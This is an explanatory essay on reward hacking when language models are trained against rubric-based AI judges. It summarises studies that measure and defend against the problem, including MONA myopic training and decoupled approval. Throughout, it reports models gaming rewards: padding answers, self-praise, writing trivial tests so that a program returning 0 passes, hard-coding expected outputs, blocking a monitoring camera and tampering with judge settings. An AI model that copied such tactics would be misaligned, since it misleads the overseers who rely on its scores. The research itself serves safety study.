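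A document settles only some parts of a grade. Suppose the judge of the warfarin reply also has the official warfarin leaflet.

| Criterion | Points | What the leaflet settles | What it leaves to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | 5 | That ibuprofen raises the risk | Whether a vague warning counts |
| Advises asking the prescriber first | 3 | That this is the standard advice | Whether "check with someone" counts |
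| Uses plain language | 2 | Nothing | The whole verdict |
| Recommends a dose without caution | −4 | Which cautions are needed | Whether the reply's caution is enough |

On most replies, any competent judge would give the same verdict on the criteria that carry 12 of the 14 points. The judge's own assessment would decide the 2 points for plain language and the borderline cases on the other criteria. The judge in Bhattarai and colleagues' system has more discretion because it can award any fraction of a criterion's points, although each criterion lists required elements and expected keywords to guide it.

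Splitting the grade into several criteria also reduces the effect of random errors by the judge. If errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the total falls by a factor of

M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the warfarin rubric, with the dose criterion rephrased so that its weight is positive, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares is 14² / (25 + 9 + 4 + 16) = 196/54, or about 3.6. The typical random error in the total is therefore about half that of a single verdict, but errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel.

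A grade that hardly depends on the judge's opinion can still depend on the rubric writer's opinion, because a leaflet or clinical guideline doesn't set how much each fact counts toward the grade. In Bhattarai and colleagues' system, GPT-OSS-120B chose which facts in each passage mattered and how much. Automated checks confirmed that every rubric had the required fields and enough criteria, but no person approved the individual criteria.

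The leaflet does connect the grade to real outcomes, though indirectly. Its warning exists because patients who combined the two drugs bled more, so a reply that repeats it passes on what researchers learned from observed outcomes. This is the strongest argument for calling a well-sourced grade a stand-in for outcomes. But the grade is supposed to be evidence about the reply, and those patients' experience is evidence about the drugs. The leaflet doesn't show whether a patient who reads the warning will avoid ibuprofen.

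## What happens when a model is trained hard against an AI judge?

If a developer trains a model against an AI judge for long enough, the judge's scores often keep rising after the answers stop improving. In several experiments, the answers then got worse. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without the model intending to cheat, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

When the judge uses a rubric, a model can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may wrongly find that an answer meets a criterion, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. Fooling the judge resembles the failure of an approval signal, as when an employee wins approval for work the boss hasn't read closely. Exploiting a gap in the rubric resembles the failure of an outcome signal, as when a drug improves a surrogate endpoint while patients get sicker.

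### How often does the judge give undeserved credit?

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to distinguish these failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts, without affecting training. Since the panel and the training judge applied the same criteria to the same answers, any difference between their scores came from the grading.

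The researchers then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. Suppose that on the warfarin prompt the judge newly credits the policy with stating the bleeding risk (5 points) and using plain language (2 points), but all three panel models find no bleeding warning in the answer. The rate for that prompt is 5/7, or 71%. Counting only new credit isolates what the policy learned in the latest training. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts against the judge only if all three panel models reject it.

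| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the most recently awarded credit. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a criterion in 10.3% of verdicts. That figure is much lower partly because it is a share of all verdicts, including the many correct rejections.

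The policy improved at first, and the panel's score for its medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. That score then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Under the weak judge, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the scores in their table work out to about 19%. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Larger policies also exploited the weak judge. With Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

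An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted how much the two judges differed in training. Against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. In training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. The experts had graded a fixed set of answers, whereas training keeps moving the policy toward answers that the judge overrates, so a somewhat less accurate judge can do much more damage.

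### The mistakes judges make

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three types.

| Mistake | Share | How it might look in a warfarin reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires a warning and a reason, and the reply gives only the warning |
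| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The reply says to be careful with painkillers, and the judge infers a warning about bleeding |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The reply mentions an upset stomach, and the judge counts this as the bleeding risk |

These shares barely changed over training and differed little between subjects or judges. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect a general limit of rubric checking rather than the weaknesses of one judge. But the same model explained every case, which could make the judges' mistakes look more alike than they are. A busy physician skimming a reply could also make any of these mistakes.

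Few developers can afford to run three frontier models throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the policy is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weak judges, it therefore stopped rising in mid-training, when GPT-4o-mini's scores still gave no reason to stop.

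### Giving the judge a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of the judge's biases, so it is hard to tell which one the policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bias on purpose. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

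The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, for eight runs in total. The "clean" scores came from Qwen3.5-27B with no bonus added, but they still include any biases that model already had.

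In six of the eight runs, the reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the runs for blessing phrases on VerInstruct and for the layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

They dated the start of reward hacking to the step at which the bonus had visibly widened the gap between the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The start ranged from step 68, for blessing phrases on HealthBench, to step 478, for self-praise on VerInstruct. The timing depended on whether the feature already accompanied good answers early in training. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on both datasets. The other features were about as common in good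 answers as in poor ones, and the policy exploited them all by step 301. Six runs are few, but the pattern is plausible because training for quality also spreads features that tend to accompany it.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 47.4 |
| Clean judge and a bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Clean judge and a bonus for blessing phrases | 43.2 |
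| Clean judge and a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonuses for words and blessings wiped out most of the gain from training, and the bonus for self-praise left the policy worse than it started. The damage is probably larger than an ordinary judge's bias would cause, because the bonus was comparable in size to the quality score. How soon hacking began was still linked to a feature's early association with good answers when the bonus was set to 0.3 or 1.0.

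Wang and colleagues also tested ways of detecting the change from training logs, without access to the separate scores. Monitors that read the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared answers from early and late in training found all six, and its estimates of when the changes started were off by a combined total of 120 steps. A rise in self-praising answers over hundreds of steps is easier to notice than the problem in a single answer, which may just look eager.

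### When the judge is right and the answers still get worse

A better judge did not remove the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy they had trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

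| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including required content, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of required content that answers included rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but their success at avoiding faults slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

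The warfarin rubric has the same weakness, although 4 of its 14 points are for avoiding a fault. Suppose a reply does everything that answer B did and adds that aspirin would be a safe substitute for ibuprofen. That advice is dangerous because aspirin also makes bleeding more likely. But no criterion mentions other painkillers, so even a perfectly accurate judge would give the reply 14/14. A physician can much more easily list the few things a good reply must say than all the false things it might add.

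The panel that compared answers without rubrics was still told to rate completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, and to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. Some of the preference for the untrained policy may therefore come from instructions that favored brevity. The fall in factual correctness is harder to explain that way. However, as answers met more of the content criteria, they made more correct claims as well as more wrong ones, and the share that were wrong hardly changed.

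Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where criteria about faults carry 22.5% of the rubric weight. The overall rating fell by 0.24, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. Among prompts where grading with the rubric and grading without it both picked a winner, they picked the same one 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the original prompts. This fits the explanation that lopsided rubrics cause the problem, but the prompts also differed, and nobody trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

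### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for gaps in a rubric without training anything. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 tasks that have no honest definite answer because the evidence is missing or contradictory. One model writes a rubric for each task. A second model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge scores the attacker's answer and an honest one, and another model checks the attacker's answer against a list of claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow. The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

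One task required an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave credit for answering 0.0%, even though a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug has no effect. The attacker's answer scored 100 and the honest answer scored 36.

On the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric-writing models attempted, between 8% and 26% of rubrics failed, depending on the model. On 45 tasks that Qin and colleagues selected for difficulty, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics derived directly from the lists of permitted claims never failed on those 45 tasks, so sound rubrics are possible for them. But that test is partly circular, because the same lists determined which answers counted as dishonest.

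A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better with rubrics written for each task. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker which false claim to make. A policy in training normally has to find such claims by trial and error.

Another of their experiments is closer to training under light optimization pressure. An ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. On the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the answer the rubric scored highest was always honest. A flawed rubric can therefore steer a policy toward better answers while the pressure is light, which fits the early improvement in the training runs. On the other five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected an honest one.

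The failure rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks the answers for dishonest claims. When Qin and colleagues ran three different checkers on the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking of rubric writers may still hold, but anyone quoting one of these rates should name the checker.

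Attacking a rubric can also show how to repair it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a poor answer that passed every criterion, a second confirmed the defect, and a third revised the rubric to penalize it, for up to seven rounds. On standard comparison sets, the repaired rubrics gave the higher score to the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, against 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Without the deliberately poor answers, the method reached only 72.8%. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

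The same researchers trained three small policies with the repaired rubrics and compared them with policies trained on other generated rubrics. GPT-4.1 graded the results, and their method did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by small margins. They call the evidence that it reduces reward hacking "indirect". The policies trained with the repaired rubrics kept their lead when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, but the researchers did not measure undeserved credit during training.

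### Dropping criteria at random

Another remedy varies the reward during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reasoned that a fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. A stock summary that satisfies "well organized" on one prompt will satisfy it on thousands. So at each training step they removed a random share of the criteria from the reward, keeping at least three. They removed the same criteria for every answer in a GRPO group, so the scores remained comparable. The warfarin rubric has four criteria, so one would be removed at each step, and on some steps the policy would get no reward for plain language.

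One study trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, both graded the models' answers to new prompts. With the full rubric, Claude's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%.

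| Score from the stronger judge | Medicine: best | Medicine: late in training | Science: best | Science: late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across the three policy sizes, dropout slowed the decline in scores, raising late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it barely changed the best scores. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would do about as well with the full rubric, although finding that moment requires a stronger judge or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave lower scores than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

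Dropout also left most of the undeserved credit in place. Late in the medical run, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and the stronger judge rejected was 40.4% with the full rubric and 37.2% with half of it dropped. Yang and colleagues got somewhat better results when they dropped similar criteria together, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric keeps rewarding the same habit. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

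### Do the two failures separate approval from measurement?

The two failures seem to match two classifications of the judge reward. Approval fails when the person giving it is careless, as a judge is when it accepts an implied warning. A metric fails when it is measured accurately but no longer tracks what matters. The drugs in the arrhythmia trial did suppress extra heartbeats, and the trained policy's answers were more complete. On this view the reward is part approval and part metric, and the results with the strong judge roughly indicate the proportions. Replacing the weak judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The remaining fall would mostly be due to the rubrics.

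But each failure also fits the other description. A judge's mistakes could be measurement error, like the wrong readings from a faulty blood-pressure cuff, which nobody would call approval. An incomplete rubric can also be a failure of approval, because its writer might not approve of a reply that buries the listed features in thousands of characters. A short rubric, like a hasty verdict, can therefore be a poor estimate of the considered rating in Christiano's definition.

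A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but no judge can deduct points for a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Catching such a fault takes a better rubric or a judgment of the whole answer. Mahmoud's panel models preferred the trained policy when they applied the rubrics, but the untrained one when they judged whole answers. The rubric score was therefore closer to a count of features that the rubric writer had approved in advance than to a model's approval of the answer, and it kept rising after the models' opinion of the answers had fallen. That makes the signal a mixture, because someone's judgment chooses the features but the total then behaves like a metric.

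Neither failure makes the reward an outcome signal, meaning one based on an observed consequence. If a reward depended on whether patients bled, a reply that hinted at the warning without stating it would get a higher reward only if patients understood the hint.

The training studies also can't detect a harmful reply that every model approves of. They define undeserved credit as credit that a stronger judge rejects, and that judge is another language model. If a reassuring tone led patients to ignore a correct bleeding warning, but the training judge and the panel both approved of the tone, the measured exploitation rate would be zero. If the grade is supposed to stand in for patients' outcomes, this is the failure that matters most.

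The panel may also have rejected some credit that was deserved in the strong-judge runs, since its members' macro-F1 scores against experts' verdicts were 79.4 to 81.3, about the same as the strong training judge's. The experts had graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the trained policies, so we can't tell from their verdicts whether physicians would agree that the trained policies got worse.

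The dropout study partly addresses the concern that the stronger judge may itself be biased. A fixed bias would make the stronger judge's scores consistently too high or too low, but it could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. A bias whose effect grew during training could. For example, a stronger judge that disliked long answers would give the policy lower and lower scores as its answers grew, and the researchers accept that the two curves alone can't rule this out. They also examined the answers, which were clearly bad regardless of either judge's scores. Late in the science run with the full rubric, every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

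## Does it matter whether the model wrote one answer or took many steps?

The number of steps matters a lot because it determines what the judge's grade rewards. When the model writes one reply, the grade rewards that reply. When an agent searches the web, edits files and then submits a report, the grade on the report also rewards every earlier step, including steps the judge never saw. An early step can earn reward because it made the report more likely to pass, even if anyone watching would have objected to it.

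Suppose the chatbot answering the warfarin question becomes an agent that searches for information about the two drugs, saves one source to a file, and writes its reply. The judge checks the reply against the saved source. GRPO gives the whole run one advantage, so a high grade makes the search, the choice of source and the wording of the reply all more likely.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the policy can react to. By that definition, a long chain of thought followed by a reply is a single step, since nothing outside the policy happens in between. A web search ends a step, because the policy reads the results before it acts again.

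### What ordinary and myopic training maximize

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) changes which rewards count toward each action. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it for agents whose plans people may not understand well enough to check.

Let s_i be the situation at step i, a_i the action the agent takes there, r the reward and T the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes

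r(s_i, a_i) + E[sum of γ^(j−i) × r(s_j, a_j), for j = i+1 to T]

E stands for the average over the ways the rest of the run could go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Myopic training keeps only the first term:

r(s_i, a_i)

This is the same as setting γ to 0. A purely myopic agent learns nothing from what its actions make possible later, so it may never learn to do groundwork. MONA supplies the missing foresight through a second reward:

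r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the step, and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training does not credit the action with rewards from later steps, so those steps affect its reward only through the overseer's estimate.

In the warfarin example, suppose the agent can save either the official leaflet or a short web page that says only that ibuprofen can upset the stomach. In both cases it then writes the same plain-language reply, which tells the patient to ask the prescriber, mentions an upset stomach and recommends no dose. A judge given the leaflet sees that the reply lacks the bleeding warning and scores it 9/14. A judge given the web page accepts the upset stomach as the warning and scores it 14/14. A separate grader scores the choice of source before the agent writes its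 reply. The numbers are invented.

| First step | Score for the step | Later score for the reply | What ordinary training compares (γ = 1) | What MONA compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the leaflet | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Save the web page | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training favors the web page, while MONA favors the leaflet. The source grader only had to rate the weaker source a little lower and didn't need to detect the trick.

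### With one step, the two objectives coincide

If a run has only one step, there are no later rewards to add, so the ordinary and myopic objectives are both r(s_1, a_1). Training a policy to write a single reply is therefore myopic, even if the developer didn't intend it. The reply is the whole action and the judge grades it before anyone uses it, so the grade works as approval of an action.

Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as earning a high reward through one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough on its own. Padding a reply or praising one's own answer, as policies learned to do in the rubric experiments, is single-step hacking. MONA doesn't prevent it, because there is no later reward to cut off.

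In a conversation, the same rubric can become an end-of-task target. If a developer grades only the last message of a ten-message consultation but trains on all ten, the model can raise its grade by steering the patient toward a question that is easy to answer well. Treating the consultation as one long step would not help, because the judge would still grade the last message without knowing how the patient came to ask that question. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to choose steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

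### Which later states an agent has an incentive to control

MONA only works if the overseer's approval does not depend on observing what the action led to, though the overseer may put a lot of effort into predicting it. This excludes several automatic ways of labelling steps, such as finishing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often the answer is right.

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more of what training maximizes by controlling that thing directly.

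- When an ordinary agent takes action a_i, it has a control incentive on every state and every reward from step i to step T.
- When a MONA agent takes action a_i, it has a control incentive on the state the action leads to and on the two rewards for that step, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow for each causal influence. A control incentive on a state exists only if a path of arrows runs from the action, through that state, to a reward that counts toward the action. The action affects later states, which affect later rewards. Ordinary training counts those rewards toward the action, but MONA does not, so under MONA no path through a later state leads to a reward that counts.

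When the warfarin agent chooses a source, ordinary training therefore gives it an incentive to influence how the judge later checks the reply. MONA gives it an incentive only to choose a source that the source grader rates highly. The agent still has an incentive to mislead that grader, for instance by attaching a note that oversells the web page.

The theorem describes what training encourages, and Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not guarantee good behavior. An agent might accidentally take the first step of a hack because that step also looked good by itself. A policy might also have developed a tendency to hack rewards before this training began.

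### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on programming problems, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. In the first step, the model wrote ten test cases for a problem described in ordinary language, each with an input and the expected output. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

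The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same scores for each step. The ordinary agents earned high rewards by writing correct but trivial tests. For a problem about counting items in a list, for example, an agent might test only the empty list, where the answer is 0, and then submit a program that always returns 0. The ordinary agents' programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA agents earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

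Both groups had a grade for each step, so step grades alone did not prevent the hack. Under ordinary training, the reward for the program also counted toward the earlier step of writing the tests, which rewarded the model for writing easy ones. Process supervision, as usually understood, therefore protects against this kind of hacking only if the credit for each step excludes later rewards.

The experiment is small and artificial. The runs had two steps, and the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, which they think changed its learning in subtle ways. In a 2025 podcast interview, the host, Filan, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, why myopic training would discourage easy tests when they are also correct. Lindner replied that the grader probably scored fuller tests slightly higher, even though its instructions covered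 only correctness. He thinks this makes the grader a fair model of a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds trivial ones odd. He said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

So MONA's success partly depends on the step grader rating a good first step at least slightly above the first step of a hack. If the source grader in the warfarin example had given the leaflet and the web page the same score, training would have favored neither, and the policy would have chosen between them according to its existing habits.

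In some runs, the agent also used a single-step hack. It wrote reasonable tests and then a program that listed the expected output for each one. The penalty for long code was meant to discourage this. Lindner argues that such a hack is easier to detect and fix than one spread over several steps.

### What the short horizon costs

Approval also limits how well a MONA agent can perform. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its Go match against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert observers and turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would rarely, if ever, produce such a move. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that it is a good example, because commentators seemed to make sense of the move once they had seen it. A MONA agent only needs an overseer who can recognize a good move.

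Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the approval need not limit the agent to its overseer's level. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to receive after it, a perfectly optimized MONA agent receives at least as much reward as the expert in every situation, because it can pick the best action at each step and the expert might not.

A third setting, Camera Dropbox, let the researchers vary how far ahead the agent optimized. The agent moves boxes on a grid and earns a point for each one it pushes into a hole, but a camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can hack this by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Agents with a short horizon did the task as intended, while agents with a longer one learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the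 task at all, so a poor overseer narrows the range of horizons that are long enough for the task but too short for the hack. They developed MONA for more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025, whose mistakes they considered detectable and fixable.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In another two-step task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the grader's opinion of the first step with the score that a model with fixed weights earned by finishing the task from that point. Training was still myopic, but the agent soon learned to prepare the first step so that the fixed model would earn a high score in a way the developers did not want. Multi-step reward hacking had returned because approval of the first step now depended on the outcome.

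They list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally, and asks whether the action would help | The overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent can't learn strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see |
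| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The market may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack would produce it |
| Finishes the task personally in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
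| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and computes the reward from the result | This is ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second way to be right in many cases, and they used it in their test-writing experiment. A rubric could also be used this way if physicians decided in advance what a good search looks like and a judge applied their criteria before the agent wrote its reply. If the developer instead chose the criteria by checking which searches had led to high-scoring replies, the judge's scores would pass information about outcomes back to the search, even though the rubric's wording might be identical.

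Nobody has yet measured how quickly the protection weakens from the top of the table to the bottom in a realistic setting. Farquhar and colleagues left this to future work, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, still treats it as an open problem.

### When the agent can influence its judge

An agent that edits files might be able to edit something the judge relies on. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a defense in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the policy generates two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the policy learns only from the overseer's score of the other.

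Suppose the warfarin agent changes a settings file so that every later score goes up by 3 points. In ordinary training, the agent gets the extra points for the action that changed the file, so training reinforces that action. With decoupled approval, the judge scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent carried out, and the extra points go to the scored action. On average, all candidate actions benefit equally, so the extra points cancel out. Uesato and colleagues prove that the expected update is then the same as it would have been without tampering. In their simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still did the task well.

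The proof assumes that tampering shifts the score of every action by the same amount. It would not cover an edit that told the judge to give full marks to any reply naming a certain painkiller. Decoupling also would not help with a reply whose own wording misleads the judge, because that wording is part of the action being scored. The undeserved credit in the single-reply experiments was of this kind, so decoupling would not have removed it.

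### A research agent graded on its final report

Developers have begun to train agents on rubric grades, and in the best-documented case the grades cover only the finished report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate example runs, most of them by stronger models. They then used reinforcement learning on open-ended research questions. The agent searches the web and scientific papers, reads pages, and writes a long answer with citations.

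For each criterion, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the final answer and that criterion, but not the searches. Training then reinforces the whole run according to the result, so a search gets credit for the report that followed it. The only direct reward for searching depends on how many searches the model runs, up to three, and not on what they find.

The steps do affect the rubric. During training, GPT-4.1 reads several attempts at the same question, including their search results, and writes new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Software discards any criterion on which every attempt scored the same. For example, if some attempts contained passages copied word for word to make their citations look accurate, GPT-4.1 could add a criterion against copying. The judge still applies these criteria only to the final answer.

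| Stage | Average on four research benchmarks | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 31.9 | 5.9 |
| After imitating example runs | 53.9 | 38.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on rubric grades | 65.6 | 52.8 |

Imitation produced about two-thirds of the total gain, and reinforcement learning added almost 12 points. Both the evolving rubrics and a fixed set did better than random rewards, so not just any reward would have helped. In a shorter run, the agent still improved to 58.3 with an untrained Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models.

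These scores measure the quality of reports, and don't show whether the agent learned early steps that only made its reports more likely to satisfy the judge. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks, and they suspect that some had adapted to the training judge. For part of the training, a judge also checked the report's claims against the passages the agent had cited. This resembles the test-writing experiment, because the agent influenced both the claims and the evidence for them. It could have earned more reward by favoring claims that were easy to support. Versions trained with and without this citation reward performed about equally well, so that reward did not cause the gains, but the comparison does not show whether the reward changed which sources the agent chose.

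### An agent graded at every step

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades each step separately. Its agent answers questions that require several searches, such as "When was the university where this person taught founded?" For each search and for the final answer, a second model writes three criteria and scores the step on each, from −1 to 1. The step's score, s_t, is the average of the three. The training connects these scores to the result in two ways, although scoring each step looks like approval of individual actions.

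The scoring model learns by making the step scores add up to the final result R, which is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. It minimizes

(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T − R)²

The policy then learns from each step's score plus the scores of all later steps:

G_t = s_t + s_(t+1) + … + s_T

Tian and colleagues subtract the average G for steps at the same position, so that a late search isn't penalized merely for being late. If the scoring model fits perfectly, the scores add up to R, and therefore

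G_t = R − (s_1 + … + s_(t−1))

The scores in the brackets are for steps the agent has already taken, so at step t it can raise G_t only by raising R. With a perfect fit, the step scores give the agent the same incentives as ordinary training on the answer key. In practice the fit is imperfect, so the scoring model's rating of a step has some influence of its own. ARCO still differs from MONA in both respects, because it fits the step scores to observed results and credits each step with later scores.

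Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three question sets with two small policies, and it had the highest rate of exactly correct answers in all six combinations. It beat the best policy trained only on the answer key by 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points, and the best policy trained on a rubric grade of the whole run by 0.8 to 6.2 points. Each test had 500 questions, so a lead of 1.4 points is only seven questions, but leading in all six combinations is some evidence of a real gain.

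Grading the whole run with a rubric did worse than the plain answer check in five of the six combinations. One of the whole-run methods used DR Tulu's evolving rubric. This is weak evidence about rubrics for research reports, because these questions have short answers that a program can match, and a judge adds mostly noise where a reliable check exists. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of grading steps, because the whole-run methods used a fixed outside judge while ARCO's scoring model kept learning.

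Criteria written for each step helped in some settings. When Tian and colleagues replaced these with the same three criteria for every step, the Qwen policy's score on one question set fell from 42.8% to 38.0%, though the loss on another set was much smaller. But the step-specific criteria describe their steps only loosely. Given a rubric and four actions from the same run, GPT-4o-mini matched the rubric to its action 42% to 55% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

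The warfarin agent has no answer key to supply R. To use ARCO's method, a developer would have to substitute the judge's grade of the final reply, and the score for each search would then be fitted to that grade, including any mistakes in it. If the judge mistakenly accepted an upset stomach as a warning sign of bleeding, the scoring model would learn to give credit to the search that found the web page.

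## Is a rubric grade a third kind of signal?

A rubric grade is arguably a third kind of signal, because the score depends on a written standard and not directly on anyone's opinion of the answer. The case is strongest for criteria whose wording determines the verdict and weakest for criteria that leave most of the decision to the judge. Most rubrics contain both, so classifying each criterion separately is more accurate than classifying the reward as a whole.

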